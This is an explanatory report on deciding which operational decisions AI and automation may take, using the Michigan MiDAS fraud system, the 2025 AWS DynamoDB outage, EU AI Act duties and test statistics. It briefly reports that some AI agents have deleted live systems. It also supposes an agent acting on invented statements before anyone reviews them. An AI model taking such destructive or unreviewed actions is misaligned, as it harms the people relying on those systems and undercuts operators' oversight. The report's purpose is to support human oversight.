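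Fraud cases rose immediately after the launch, and the agency had established nearly 27,000 by the following year, Metro Times reported. The state has acknowledged that MiDAS wrongly accused at least 20,000 people, and possibly 40,000. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, the error rate was as high as 93% and the accused faced penalties of four times the disputed amount. The backlog of appeals is harder to attribute to MiDAS because it started to grow in June 2013, before the system went live. It peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to a state audit that FOX 17 (2016) described.

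Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the agency's policy unit, testified that he had recommended against using the logic trees for fraud and that his superiors had not acted on his advice. Other staff told the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, and around August 2015 she had the automatic decisions switched off. The next month, the US Department of Labor wrote to her that an automated system is not allowed to determine fraud. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

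Compensation took much longer. In January 2024, a Michigan court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). The settlement averaged about $6,700 per person and came more than eight years after the automatic decisions ended. In the separate federal lawsuit, an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors in 2023 because the plaintiffs had not shown that the procedures broke any clearly established law.

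### Automated components interact in an unforeseen way

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage. One of its services, DynamoDB, is a database that many customers and other AWS services rely on. To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the database's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory. AWS constantly changes these addresses as it adds equipment or works around faults, so it uses software to keep the directory up to date.

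The software has two parts. A Planner regularly writes a new plan for directing traffic, and an Enactor enters the plan in the directory. AWS runs three Enactors in separate zones so that one can fail without stopping the updates. On the night of October 19, 2025, they interfered with each other. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025) gives this sequence:

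1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force. It then fell unusually far behind while trying to apply it.
2. The Planner kept writing newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of these and began a routine clean-up of very old plans.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the one in use. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region.

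Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of several processes acts first. No Enactor could repair the system after the empty entry, so engineers had to restore it by hand. The only safeguard against an old plan was a check at the start of each update, which did not cover what happened later. A rule against deleting the plan in use would have prevented the empty entry whatever the order of events. AWS has since said it would fix the race condition and add protections against incorrect plans.

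New connections to DynamoDB failed for just under three hours, from 11:48 pm to about 2:40 am Pacific time. The wider disruption lasted more than 14 hours, until 2:20 pm the next day, and affected most services in Amazon's most popular region, according to InfoQ (2025).

Failures that began after DynamoDB had recovered accounted for much of the extra time. EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, tracks its physical servers with leases that it must renew every few minutes using DynamoDB. The leases gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB recovered, EC2 tried to renew so many at once that requests timed out and rejoined the queue, making it longer. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted some machines, and all the leases were back by 5:28 am.

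New virtual computers then started up before their network connections were ready. Automatic health checks marked some working equipment as faulty and took it out of service, which left some customers with too little capacity. At 9:36 am, engineers switched off this automatic removal to bring the healthy equipment back. The safeguard had made the outage worse because nobody had designed it to handle late network information.

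The DynamoDB disruption also affected call centres that organisations run on Amazon Connect. Some callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence, and some staff could not sign in.

### What makes errors spread

Speed matters because an automated system can repeat an error many times before anyone stops it. The number of wrong decisions is roughly

decisions per day × share that are wrong × days until someone stops the system

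Suppose a fault makes 2% of the invented utility's 2,000 daily decisions wrong, or 40 a day. If the operators notice within an hour, they have one or two wrong decisions to correct, but after a month they have 1,200. MiDAS made automatic fraud decisions for about 22 months, so its 20,000 to 40,000 false accusations averaged 30 to 60 a day. A large office of careless clerks might have made as many errors each day. The total became so high because the agency let the system run for almost two years.

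An error also spreads when many sites use the same software. DOGE's tool misread the values of more than a thousand contracts, while a clerk making the same mistake would affect only the contracts they handled. Sites that share software can also fail at the same time, as when robotaxis stalled across San Francisco in December 2025.

AWS was lucky that the race condition did not strike more regions. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained in a talk that the address software was identical in every region (Kazuya, *AWS re:Invent 2025*, machine-made transcript), so the race condition could have struck any of them at any time. Once engineers understood this, they switched the software off worldwide and left the existing addresses in place until they had a fix.

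Running several copies of a program does not protect against a fault they share. The three Enactors would have kept the updates going if one machine had broken down, but they all ran the same code, and having three made the race possible. Many of the repair tools also depended on a working Enactor. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables two supposedly separate protections at once. Howard's talk, in Kazuya's transcript, suggests his team had practised for a stalled update, but with tools that needed a working Enactor.

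When services are tightly coupled, a fault in one quickly spreads to another because there is little time or spare capacity to contain it. EC2 depended on DynamoDB every few minutes, so it began to fail almost as soon as DynamoDB did. Some dependencies are also hard to see from outside. A defect made Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, rely on a system in Northern Virginia, so customers in every region lost one way of logging in for about an hour and a half.

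The damage was more limited where systems depended less on the parts that failed. Virtual computers that were already running stayed healthy throughout because they did not need a new lease. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although the data lagged behind.

Some failures give no sign that anything is wrong. During the outage, a program that looked up DynamoDB's address received a valid reply that contained no address and no error message. AWS had designed its support site to bypass a system that holds account information if that system failed to respond. Instead, the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass did not start and the site blocked legitimate customers from opening or viewing support cases until 2:40 am.

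An invented football match also raises no alarm, because the sentence describing it has teams, a competition and a date, as a true one would. Adding alarms does not necessarily help. The DynamoDB team received hundreds that night. One pointed directly at the cause but was lost among the rest, and Howard said the engineers needed 15 minutes to sort through them.

Errors last longer when the people who would have noticed them have left or have no authority to act. The court record from Michigan shows that collections staff spoke by phone every day to people accused of fraud but had no power to stop the collection. If callers questioned the fraud finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers. The staff who prepared files on bankrupt claimants had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid.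 Judge David Lawson, who presided over the federal case, wrote that MiDAS produced deficient notices "with much less (if any) human oversight" than the older system, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

Birmingham still had its experts, but nobody asked them to check the report. AWS also still had engineers who could rebuild the directory by hand, which is the main reason DynamoDB came back within three hours. The engineers lost time because the software had given every record a long random identifier, and these were hard for tired people to tell apart in the middle of the night.

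### How far the danger is new

The West Midlands and Veterans Affairs cases involved language models, but MiDAS and the DynamoDB outage did not. AWS engineers used an AI assistant, Amazon Q, only afterwards, to search the logs and test the repair. It helped them find the relevant minutes in the logs, but it first pointed to a failed connection at 6:49 UTC rather than the deletion at 6:48 that had caused it.

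The two cases without a language model also had the largest measured effects, which has more to do with what the systems were authorized to do than with the age of the software. MiDAS could take money from people's wages and the Enactors could change a directory that thousands of programs relied on, while Copilot could only supply a sentence for someone to copy. Four cases chosen as illustrations cannot show how often each kind of system fails, so they are not evidence that older software is more dangerous. Unreviewed decisions, shared faults and tightly coupled services are old problems, and engineers and regulators already know a good deal about them.

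Language models do add to the risks of automation, however. A conventional database of football results would have returned nothing for a match between Maccabi and West Ham, so the researcher would have seen that something was wrong. A language model can invent a plausible fixture instead. It can also read ordinary prose, so an organisation can automate judgements that used to need a person, such as whether a hospital can manage without a given contract.

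Such systems are also much easier to set up, so fewer people have a chance to question them before they start to influence decisions. Michigan spent $47 million on MiDAS and began developing it about two years before the launch, so lawyers and managers had time to raise objections, even if nobody acted on them. By contrast, Lavingia worked at DOGE for less than two months, and the Copilot search in Birmingham required no procurement and apparently no permission.

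Finding the cause afterwards may also be harder. Anyone who reads the MiDAS logic trees can find the rule that treats an unreturned questionnaire as fraud, and delete it. Lavingia's prompt is public, but no line in it explains why the model produced the figure of $34 million.

The greater danger comes from combining the two kinds of system. An agent can generate a false statement and act on it before anyone reads it, and some agents have already deleted live systems. If a benefits office replaced the MiDAS logic trees with a language model and still had no reviewer, it could send each wrongly accused person a detailed, convincing explanation of a fraud that never happened.

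## Deciding which decisions an AI may take

The harm that a false output can do depends largely on what the system is allowed to do with it. An operator therefore has to settle which decisions an AI may take before configuring anything else. For each decision, the operator can choose one of four arrangements:

- **Advice only:** the AI supplies information, and a person makes the decision and carries it out.
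- **Human review:** the AI waits for a person's approval.
- **Human supervision:** the AI acts while a person watches.
- **No AI:** people and conventional automation do the work.

### List the decisions, then look for a simpler tool

The operator should list each decision separately, because one product often makes several. A work-order assistant, for example, might draft, schedule and close orders. Someone will read a faulty draft before a crew sets out, but an order the assistant closes by mistake disappears from everyone's work queue. For each decision, the operator notes who makes it now, what information it needs, what it changes and how often it comes up.

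The more often a system makes a type of decision, the more staff time human review would take. Suppose the invented utility's 2,000 daily decisions consist of 1,200 pump commands, 700 alarm rankings and 100 work orders. Three operators on duty around the clock provide 72 hours of work a day. Reviewing each pump command for one minute would take 20 of those hours, while reviewing each work order for three minutes would take five. The utility probably has enough staff time to review the work orders but not the pump commands.

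The next step is to ask whether conventional automation would be enough. A fixed rule responds the same way every time, and engineers can test each of its branches. Starting a pump when the tank level falls below 40% needs no AI. Choosing the cheapest hours for pumping is harder because it depends on tomorrow's demand and electricity prices. Even then, the AI could be limited to a predictive model that forecasts demand, with ordinary optimisation software drawing up the schedule.

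### Four ratings for each decision

For every decision still on the list, the operator rates what would happen if the AI got it wrong.

**Severity** means the worst credible outcome, because an average hides the rare error that matters most. It should also include the combined harm of many small errors. MiDAS made tens of thousands of false fraud findings, each harming a household, before anyone stopped it.

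**Reversibility** depends on whether operators can undo a command's consequences as well as the command itself. An operator can reopen a valve in seconds, but that does not repair a pump that ran dry while the valve was closed.

**Time before harm** is useful only in comparison with the time people need:

margin = time before harm − time to notice − time to act

If an operator takes 30 minutes to notice that the pumps have stopped and ten more to restart them, six hours of water in the tank at night leaves a margin of more than five hours. At seven in the morning, with 15 minutes of water left, the margin is negative. Supervision offers no protection then, because the tank empties before the operator notices.

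**Visibility** means that somebody would notice the error without relying on the AI's own account. A supervisor cannot correct an error that nobody notices, however much time there is.

Supervision suits decisions whose errors are visible and reversible and leave a comfortable margin. Review suits decisions that can wait for approval, if the reviewer has something to check them against. If an error would be hard to see, the AI should only advise, and the person deciding should still see the original information. If an error could kill or seriously injure people and nobody could reliably stop it in time, the operator should keep the AI out of the decision. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, so the operator should write them down before rating any decisions. Otherwise, managers will be tempted to adjust them to fit a product they have already bought.

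### Four decisions at the water utility

The table applies these ratings to three decisions that the invented utility's AI already makes and a fourth that the managers are considering.

| Decision | Worst credible outcome | Reversible? | Time before harm | Error visible? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a work order | A crew closes the wrong valve and cuts off a street | Yes, within hours | Hours to days | Yes, if the reviewer checks the valve register | Human review |
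| Rank alarms | Operators overlook a burst main or contamination | Often not | Minutes to hours | Rarely | Advice only |
| Schedule pumps | The tank runs empty and pressure falls | Mostly | Hours with a full tank, minutes with a nearly empty one | Yes, in level and pressure readings | Human supervision |
| Change chemical dosing | Unsafe water reaches homes | No, once people drink it | Minutes to hours | Only with a separate, working analyser | No AI |

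Drafting a work order is the easiest task to permit, because a draft has no effect until someone approves it. Permission to draft an order should not include permission to close one.

If the AI ranks an important alarm too low, operators cannot easily tell it from an unimportant one. The AI may therefore sort the list only if every alarm stays on the screen and a fixed rule keeps the most dangerous ones at the top. Under these conditions, the AI loses its current authority to set alarms aside. The utility then has a longer list to work through, which was also a problem for engineers during the DynamoDB outage.

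An AI can schedule pumps under supervision while the tank holds enough water to give people time to step in. Below a chosen level, the old fixed rule takes over. Low pressure can also draw dirty groundwater into leaking pipes, so the utility should set that level well above empty.

Chemical dosing is the most debatable of the four. Too little chlorine lets dangerous microbes survive, and too much can be harmful. A conventional controller already measures the chlorine left in the water and adjusts the dose, so AI would add little. If both relied on the same faulty analyser, the AI would make the same mistake as the controller. But treatment engineers have used predictive models for years to suggest doses of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together. A plant that tests each suggestion in its laboratory first could reasonably let AI suggest doses but not set them. The Virginia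 district that piloted generative AI for dosing treats wastewater, which residents do not drink straight from the plant.

The operator should repeat the ratings whenever the software gains a new function, the equipment changes or the number of staff falls. If a utility cut its night shift from three people to one, the pumps would behave as before, but staff would take longer to notice a problem.

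### Levels of automation

Engineers have long described such arrangements as levels. The best-known scale appears in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, three researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It has ten levels, which correspond roughly to the four arrangements:

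| Level | What the computer does | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No AI |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Advice only |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Advice only |
| 4 | Suggests one | Advice only |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Human review |
| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then acts | Human supervision |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | Human supervision |
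| 8–10 | Acts, and informs a person only on request, only if it chooses to, or not at all | Too little information for supervision |

Parasuraman and colleagues also divided a task into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The utility's alarm system could be highly automated in gathering and analysing readings but stay at level 3 or 4 in deciding what to do. This separation is probably the most useful part of the model, because a single number for a whole product would hide these differences.

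Their method for choosing a level starts with the effects on people, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. It then considers the automation's reliability and the consequences of errors. The four ratings above start with the consequences of errors, which is quicker but can miss damage that builds up slowly. For example, an operator who never schedules the pumps may no longer be able to do it in an emergency.

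Critics object to fixed levels altogether. Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002) that dividing tasks between people and machines treats the machine as a simple substitute for a person. In practice, automation changes the work and creates new tasks, such as working out what the machine is doing and why. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It argued that the levels draw attention to the computer instead of to how people and computers work together, and that a system can perform several functions at different levels at once.

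The right level of automation also changes with the situation, as pump scheduling shows. Parasuraman and colleagues allowed for this through adaptive automation, in which the level shifts during operation. These shifts may leave operators unsure whether they or the software is in charge. A fixed trigger reduces that risk. At the utility, everyone can see the tank level and knows that the AI stops scheduling the pumps when the water falls below the chosen mark.

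The critics are right that a level gives little information about how well people and software cooperate. But an operator still has to tell staff and suppliers exactly what the software may do without approval, and a level is a convenient way to record that for one decision under stated conditions.

### What nine security agencies recommend

For industrial services, the most direct official advice comes from CISA and ASD's ACSC, in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which they wrote with seven agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It sets out four principles:

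1. Understand AI, including its particular risks and the training that staff need.
2. Consider whether there is a good case for AI in the particular operation, and how it would fit with existing equipment, data and suppliers.
3. Establish governance, with clear responsibilities and thorough testing.
4. Build oversight and failsafe mechanisms into the AI and the systems around it.

Under the second principle, as in the procedure above, operators should consider whether an established capability meets their needs before turning to something newer and more complex. The agencies illustrate the principle with a fictional project to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, which has to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Setting such targets in advance gives managers grounds for abandoning a project that misses them. The example is weaker on risk, because the agencies mention only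 that staff might replace equipment too early. A failure that the model does not predict could do far more damage.

Because AI can hallucinate and may be too unreliable for critical decisions, CISA and ASD's ACSC write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, where safety means physical safety. This does not rule out using an LLM to draft work orders or explain a manual, and predictive models remain an option for tasks such as detecting anomalies.

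The agencies also prefer that the control network push selected readings out to a separate system where the AI runs, with no standing connection back. The main reason is security, but the design also limits the effect of unintentional errors, because the AI cannot send a wrong command to a controller. The design suits alarm ranking and work orders well. Pump scheduling needs some return path, so the utility has to decide which commands to allow through it.

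Where AI does control equipment, the guidance advises limiting active control without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. Operators should set thresholds at which the service returns to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance falls too low. A utility could not do this if it had removed its old pump controller to save on maintenance. Operators should also be able to bypass or replace the AI, and should ask suppliers for a way to switch off AI features.

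All of the agencies' guidance is voluntary, and it dates from December 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, which makes some of the reliability concerns less pressing. But a more accurate model can still output a made-up reading, and the agencies' argument for an alternative that does not depend on AI applies at any error rate above zero.

### The case for delegating more

People also make serious mistakes and invent data, as language models do, so keeping AI out of a decision is not automatically the safe choice. In May 2000, bacteria from farm manure entered a well that supplied Walkerton, Ontario, Canada. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. Justice Dennis O'Connor found in his *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (2002) that the town's water operators had for years used too little chlorine and written false chlorine readings in their records.

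Letting a human overrule an automated system can also be fatal. On July 1, 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen in southern Germany. One crew received an instruction to climb from their automatic collision-avoidance system, while the air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller. The other crew followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

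Both disasters support giving more authority to conventional machines. O'Connor concluded that continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors on the well would have prevented the Walkerton outbreak (turbidity is cloudiness, a sign of possible contamination). The collision-avoidance system followed fixed logic that engineers had tested for one narrow task. The human errors therefore strengthen the case for the procedure's second step, the search for conventional automation, more than the case for a language model.

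Even so, withholding AI can lose money and put residents' health at risk. Suppose AI dosing would save the utility $20,000 a year in chemicals, and one serious dosing accident would cost $5 million. The saving would disappear if the AI raised the yearly chance of an accident by 0.4 percentage points, which is one extra accident every 250 years on average. But if the present staff have a 2% chance of an accident each year and the AI would halve it, delegating dosing to it would save another $50,000 a year on average and protect residents' health.

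The decision depends on how often people and the AI each make the rare, serious error. A few months of trial operation is too short to measure the frequency of an event expected once in 50 or 100 years. The utility issues 1,200 pump commands a day and can check them against meter readings, so evidence about those commands builds up quickly. If the AI does better than the operators on pump commands, requiring human review of them would be hard to justify.

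A ban can also fail to keep AI out. The police in Birmingham had not authorised Copilot, yet its output reached an official report. An approved tool that only advises, and whose output staff must label, may be safer than a ban that people quietly ignore. This is a much stronger argument for using AI for advice and review than for letting it act alone.

### Which systems EU law treats as high-risk

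The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its main operational duties to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Point 5 includes AI that public authorities use to judge eligibility for benefits, and AI that dispatches emergency services. Medical devices and aviation fall under product laws listed in Annex I.

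The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on July 27, 2026, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure endangers people or property. AI used only for purposes such as efficiency, convenience or non-safety automation does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

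The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of which AI systems are high-risk, based on guidelines that were still a draft in September 2026. AI that works as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is high-risk, as is AI that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic. AI that forecasts electricity demand or predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not.

Some of the examples in the Commission's draft guidelines are hard to reconcile. AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, but not if itflags the anomalies for a human operator to check. Yet the law firm Addleshaw Goddard interprets the guidelines to mean that human involvement does not affect the classification. The Commission also excludes from the high-risk category a forecasting tool whose malfunction could affect grid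 stability and disrupt supply, because the link to harm is not direct. The guidelines will not be binding, but Jones Day expects authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026).

If the invented utility were in the EU, its work-order drafts would almost certainly not be high-risk. Pump scheduling is mainly optimisation, but it could qualify if a failure would leave people without safe water. The case is strongest for chemical dosing, because a wrong dose directly endangers health. But Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes safety components as systems that infrastructure does not need in order to function. A treatment plant does need its dosing controller, so the controller may not count as one. Alarm ranking could be classified either way. The utility should keep its own ratings separate from the legal classification,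 because a missed contamination alarm is equally harmful whether or not the software is legally high-risk.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The Act separates providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use it. The utility would normally be a deployer.

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's official consolidated text, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The article does not require a person to approve every decision, so either review or supervision could satisfy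 it.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which may require backup or failsafe plans. The Act does not set a numerical error rate for a pump scheduler, so a utility has to choose its own.

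Article 26 applies to the deployer. The utility would have to:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a risk;
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

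*Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes an asymmetric division of responsibility for automation bias between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the utility deploying the system decides whether one tired operator has to watch 1,200 commands a day.

A deployer can also become a provider, for example if a utility repurposes a general-purpose assistant as a high-risk dosing system. The original provider must then supply technical documentation and information about known failure modes. Under the amended European Union rules, the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A utility should check for such a clause before it builds anything on a general model.

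The 2026 amendments postponed most of these duties:

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Articles 14, 15 and 26 for systems listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in products covered by Annex I, where they apply | August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, including existing ones | August 2, 2030, at the latest |

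The third row could matter a lot for water and power companies, which keep equipment for decades. If a supplier has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. An operator that wants the protection of Articles 14 and 15 sooner can write their requirements into the purchase contract.

### Reporting serious incidents

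Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority. An incident counts as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73* gives these limits, which run from the moment the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

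- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious incidents.

The provider may send an incomplete report and finish it later. After reporting, it must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. A deployer who discovers a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

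The word "irreversible" leaves a gap. If a pump scheduler empties the tank and half the town has no water for six hours, the disruption is serious, but a provider could argue that it was reversible because supply returned. The incident would clearly count if it seriously harmed someone.

It is also unclear when providers must start reporting. Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, the date the Commission announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The amendments kept that date but postponed the high-risk classification rules until December 2027 or later. On the most natural reading, providers have nothing to report under Article 73 until those rules apply, because no system is legally high-risk before then. A utility can avoid the uncertainty by putting a reporting duty in its contract now.

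### Automated decisions about individuals

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article doesn't cover pump schedules, because they are not decisions about a person. It could cover cutting off a household's water over an unpaid bill, and it would cover an automatic fraud finding like those MiDAS made.

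There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in a separate package on data law, so operators should check the current text.

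A decision can still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if an employee signs off on it but approves everything. Guidelines from European data protection authorities require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. A benefits office whose staff nearly always follow an AI's fraud score could face the same argument.

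### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act's high-risk rules. Operators answer to their sector regulators, whose requirements mostly apply whatever technology is used. The Environmental Protection Agency limits chlorine in drinking water to 4 milligrams per litre, and a utility that exceeds the limit is responsible even if its software caused the error. In the power sector, mandatory reliability standards require certified operators in the real-time control positions that keep the grid stable. An AI can advise these operators but cannot be certified itself. The Food and Drug Administration reviews AI software that counts as a medical device.

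This approach covers results well but covers the decision to delegate less well. A water utility must meet the chlorine limit, but no general federal rule requires it to assess a dosing decision before handing it to an AI. Some states go a little further. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025, for example, requires a risk management policy when a critical AI system controls a critical infrastructure facility.

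The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These commitments may improve the models that utilities buy, but they apply only to the developers, so each utility must still decide whether a model may control its pumps.

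## Testing before the system is allowed to decide

Before an operator lets an AI schedule pumps or rank alarms, it needs evidence that the AI's errors are rare enough. A demonstration with a few dozen correct decisions is weak evidence, because even an unreliable system can get that many right in a row. The amount of testing needed depends on the error rate the operator can accept.

### The rule of three

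Suppose an AI has an unknown error rate p, and testers give it n independent cases. It passes any one case with probability 1 − p, and all n with probability (1 − p)^n. If it makes no errors, the testers can work out the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with that result. By convention, they look for the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

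Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The result is a 95% upper bound. If the true error rate were above 3/n, a test of this size would have turned up at least one error more than 95% of the time. For the invented water utility, with its 2,000 decisions a day, the bounds are:

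| Trials without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (exact formula) | about 520 |
| 300 | 1% | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | one every five days |

The true rate may be far below the bound, but an error-free test of that size cannot show it. A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would then take about 47,000 trials. If developers fix the cause of the error, they have changed the system and must restart the count.

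Published tests are often much smaller. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could repair a faulty computer model of a solar plant by adjusting four control settings. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each succeeded in all ten sessions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in nine out of ten. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%, and nine out of ten with a rate as high as 39%. All the sessions used the same solar plant, so these bounds apply only to that case.

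### When the bound stops applying

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble live work, that the system stays the same, and that the testers recognise every error.

Trials can easily fail to be independent. If 300 test readings come from 30 storms, and the AI gets all the readings from a storm right or all of them wrong, the utility has only 30 trials and a bound of about 10%. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026) allowed for this in *FLARE*, a test of language models that restore power after a grid fault. They presented each of 800 cases with five different qualities of information and kept the five versions together when they calculated the uncertainty.

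The cases a system faces change with the season. Thirty thousand correct pump commands in a mild April are little evidence of how it will handle a January frost that bursts pipes, or a July drought.

Changing the prompt can affect one model much more than another. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary measured "regret" on a scale where 0 matches the best known plan and 1 is no better than doing nothing. When they cut the instructions to a bare description of the format, regret rose by 0.67 for one small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, and fell by 0.05 for another, Llama 3.1-8B.

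Updating a model is also risky, even when the new version is better overall. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents repair faults in computing services. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 36% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 54%. But the newer model did worse on three of the 20 tasks, and on one of them successes fell from 9 in 15 runs to 3. Chance may explain some of this, since 15 runs is a small sample. Still, a utility that relied on the older model for that task would have to test the newer one before switching.

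Testers can also misjudge results. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested agents on 41 kinds of engineering task and graded them with a program that recalculated the physics. The best agents scored close to the maximum. Tasks that every agent failed were a useful warning sign, and they led to the discovery of a bug in the grading program. Passing a wrong answer is worse for the rule of three than failing a right one, because it counts a failure as a clean trial. If testers notice only half of the errors, the upper bound on the error rate doubles.

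### Rare events and false alarms

A detector for rare events can score well in a test and be nearly useless in a control room. Suppose 1 reading in 10,000 comes from a real burst main. The AI raises an alarm for 99% of the real events (its sensitivity) and for 1% of the harmless readings. Out of a million readings:

| | Real event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 9,999 |
| No alarm | 1 | 989,901 |

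Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100, because the base rate (the share of readings that come from real events) is low. If the testers had used equal numbers of real events and harmless readings, 99% of the alarms would have been real. Overall accuracy is also misleading, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time.

Higher sensitivity would hardly help. For half of the alarms to be real, the utility would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. It could do this by requiring a second gauge to confirm each alarm, if the two gauges give false alarms independently. If one power dip can disturb both, much of the gain disappears. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare expected false positives with the base rate of true positives.

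A flood of false alarms can also make the people who check them more likely to overlook real threats, according to research on computer security centres cited in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026). The 25 practitioners interviewed for the paper worried more about missed events as they handed more work to language models. Testers therefore have to measure misses as well as false alarms, which is harder. To show that the AI misses fewer than 1% of bursts, they would need to see it catch 300 out of 300. A utility with ten bursts a year would need 30 years to collect that many, so it also has to use simulations or other utilities' records.

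### The stages of a rollout

No single kind of test covers both everyday work and rare emergencies. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend testing first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that are still separate from the live service, and only then in production. The table divides this process into five stages, with stopping rules for the invented utility's pump scheduler.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show | Result that stops the rollout |
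|---|---|---|---|
| Historical replay | Errors on thousands of past cases | What would have followed a different decision | The AI misses a known emergency or does no better than the old fixed rule |
| Simulation with injected faults | Responses to rare and dangerous faults | Anything the simulator leaves out | A command that would empty the tank, or a result worse than doing nothing |
| Running in parallel without effect | Performance on live data, with real gaps and delays | The effects of the AI's commands | An unsafe command, or decisions that arrive too late |
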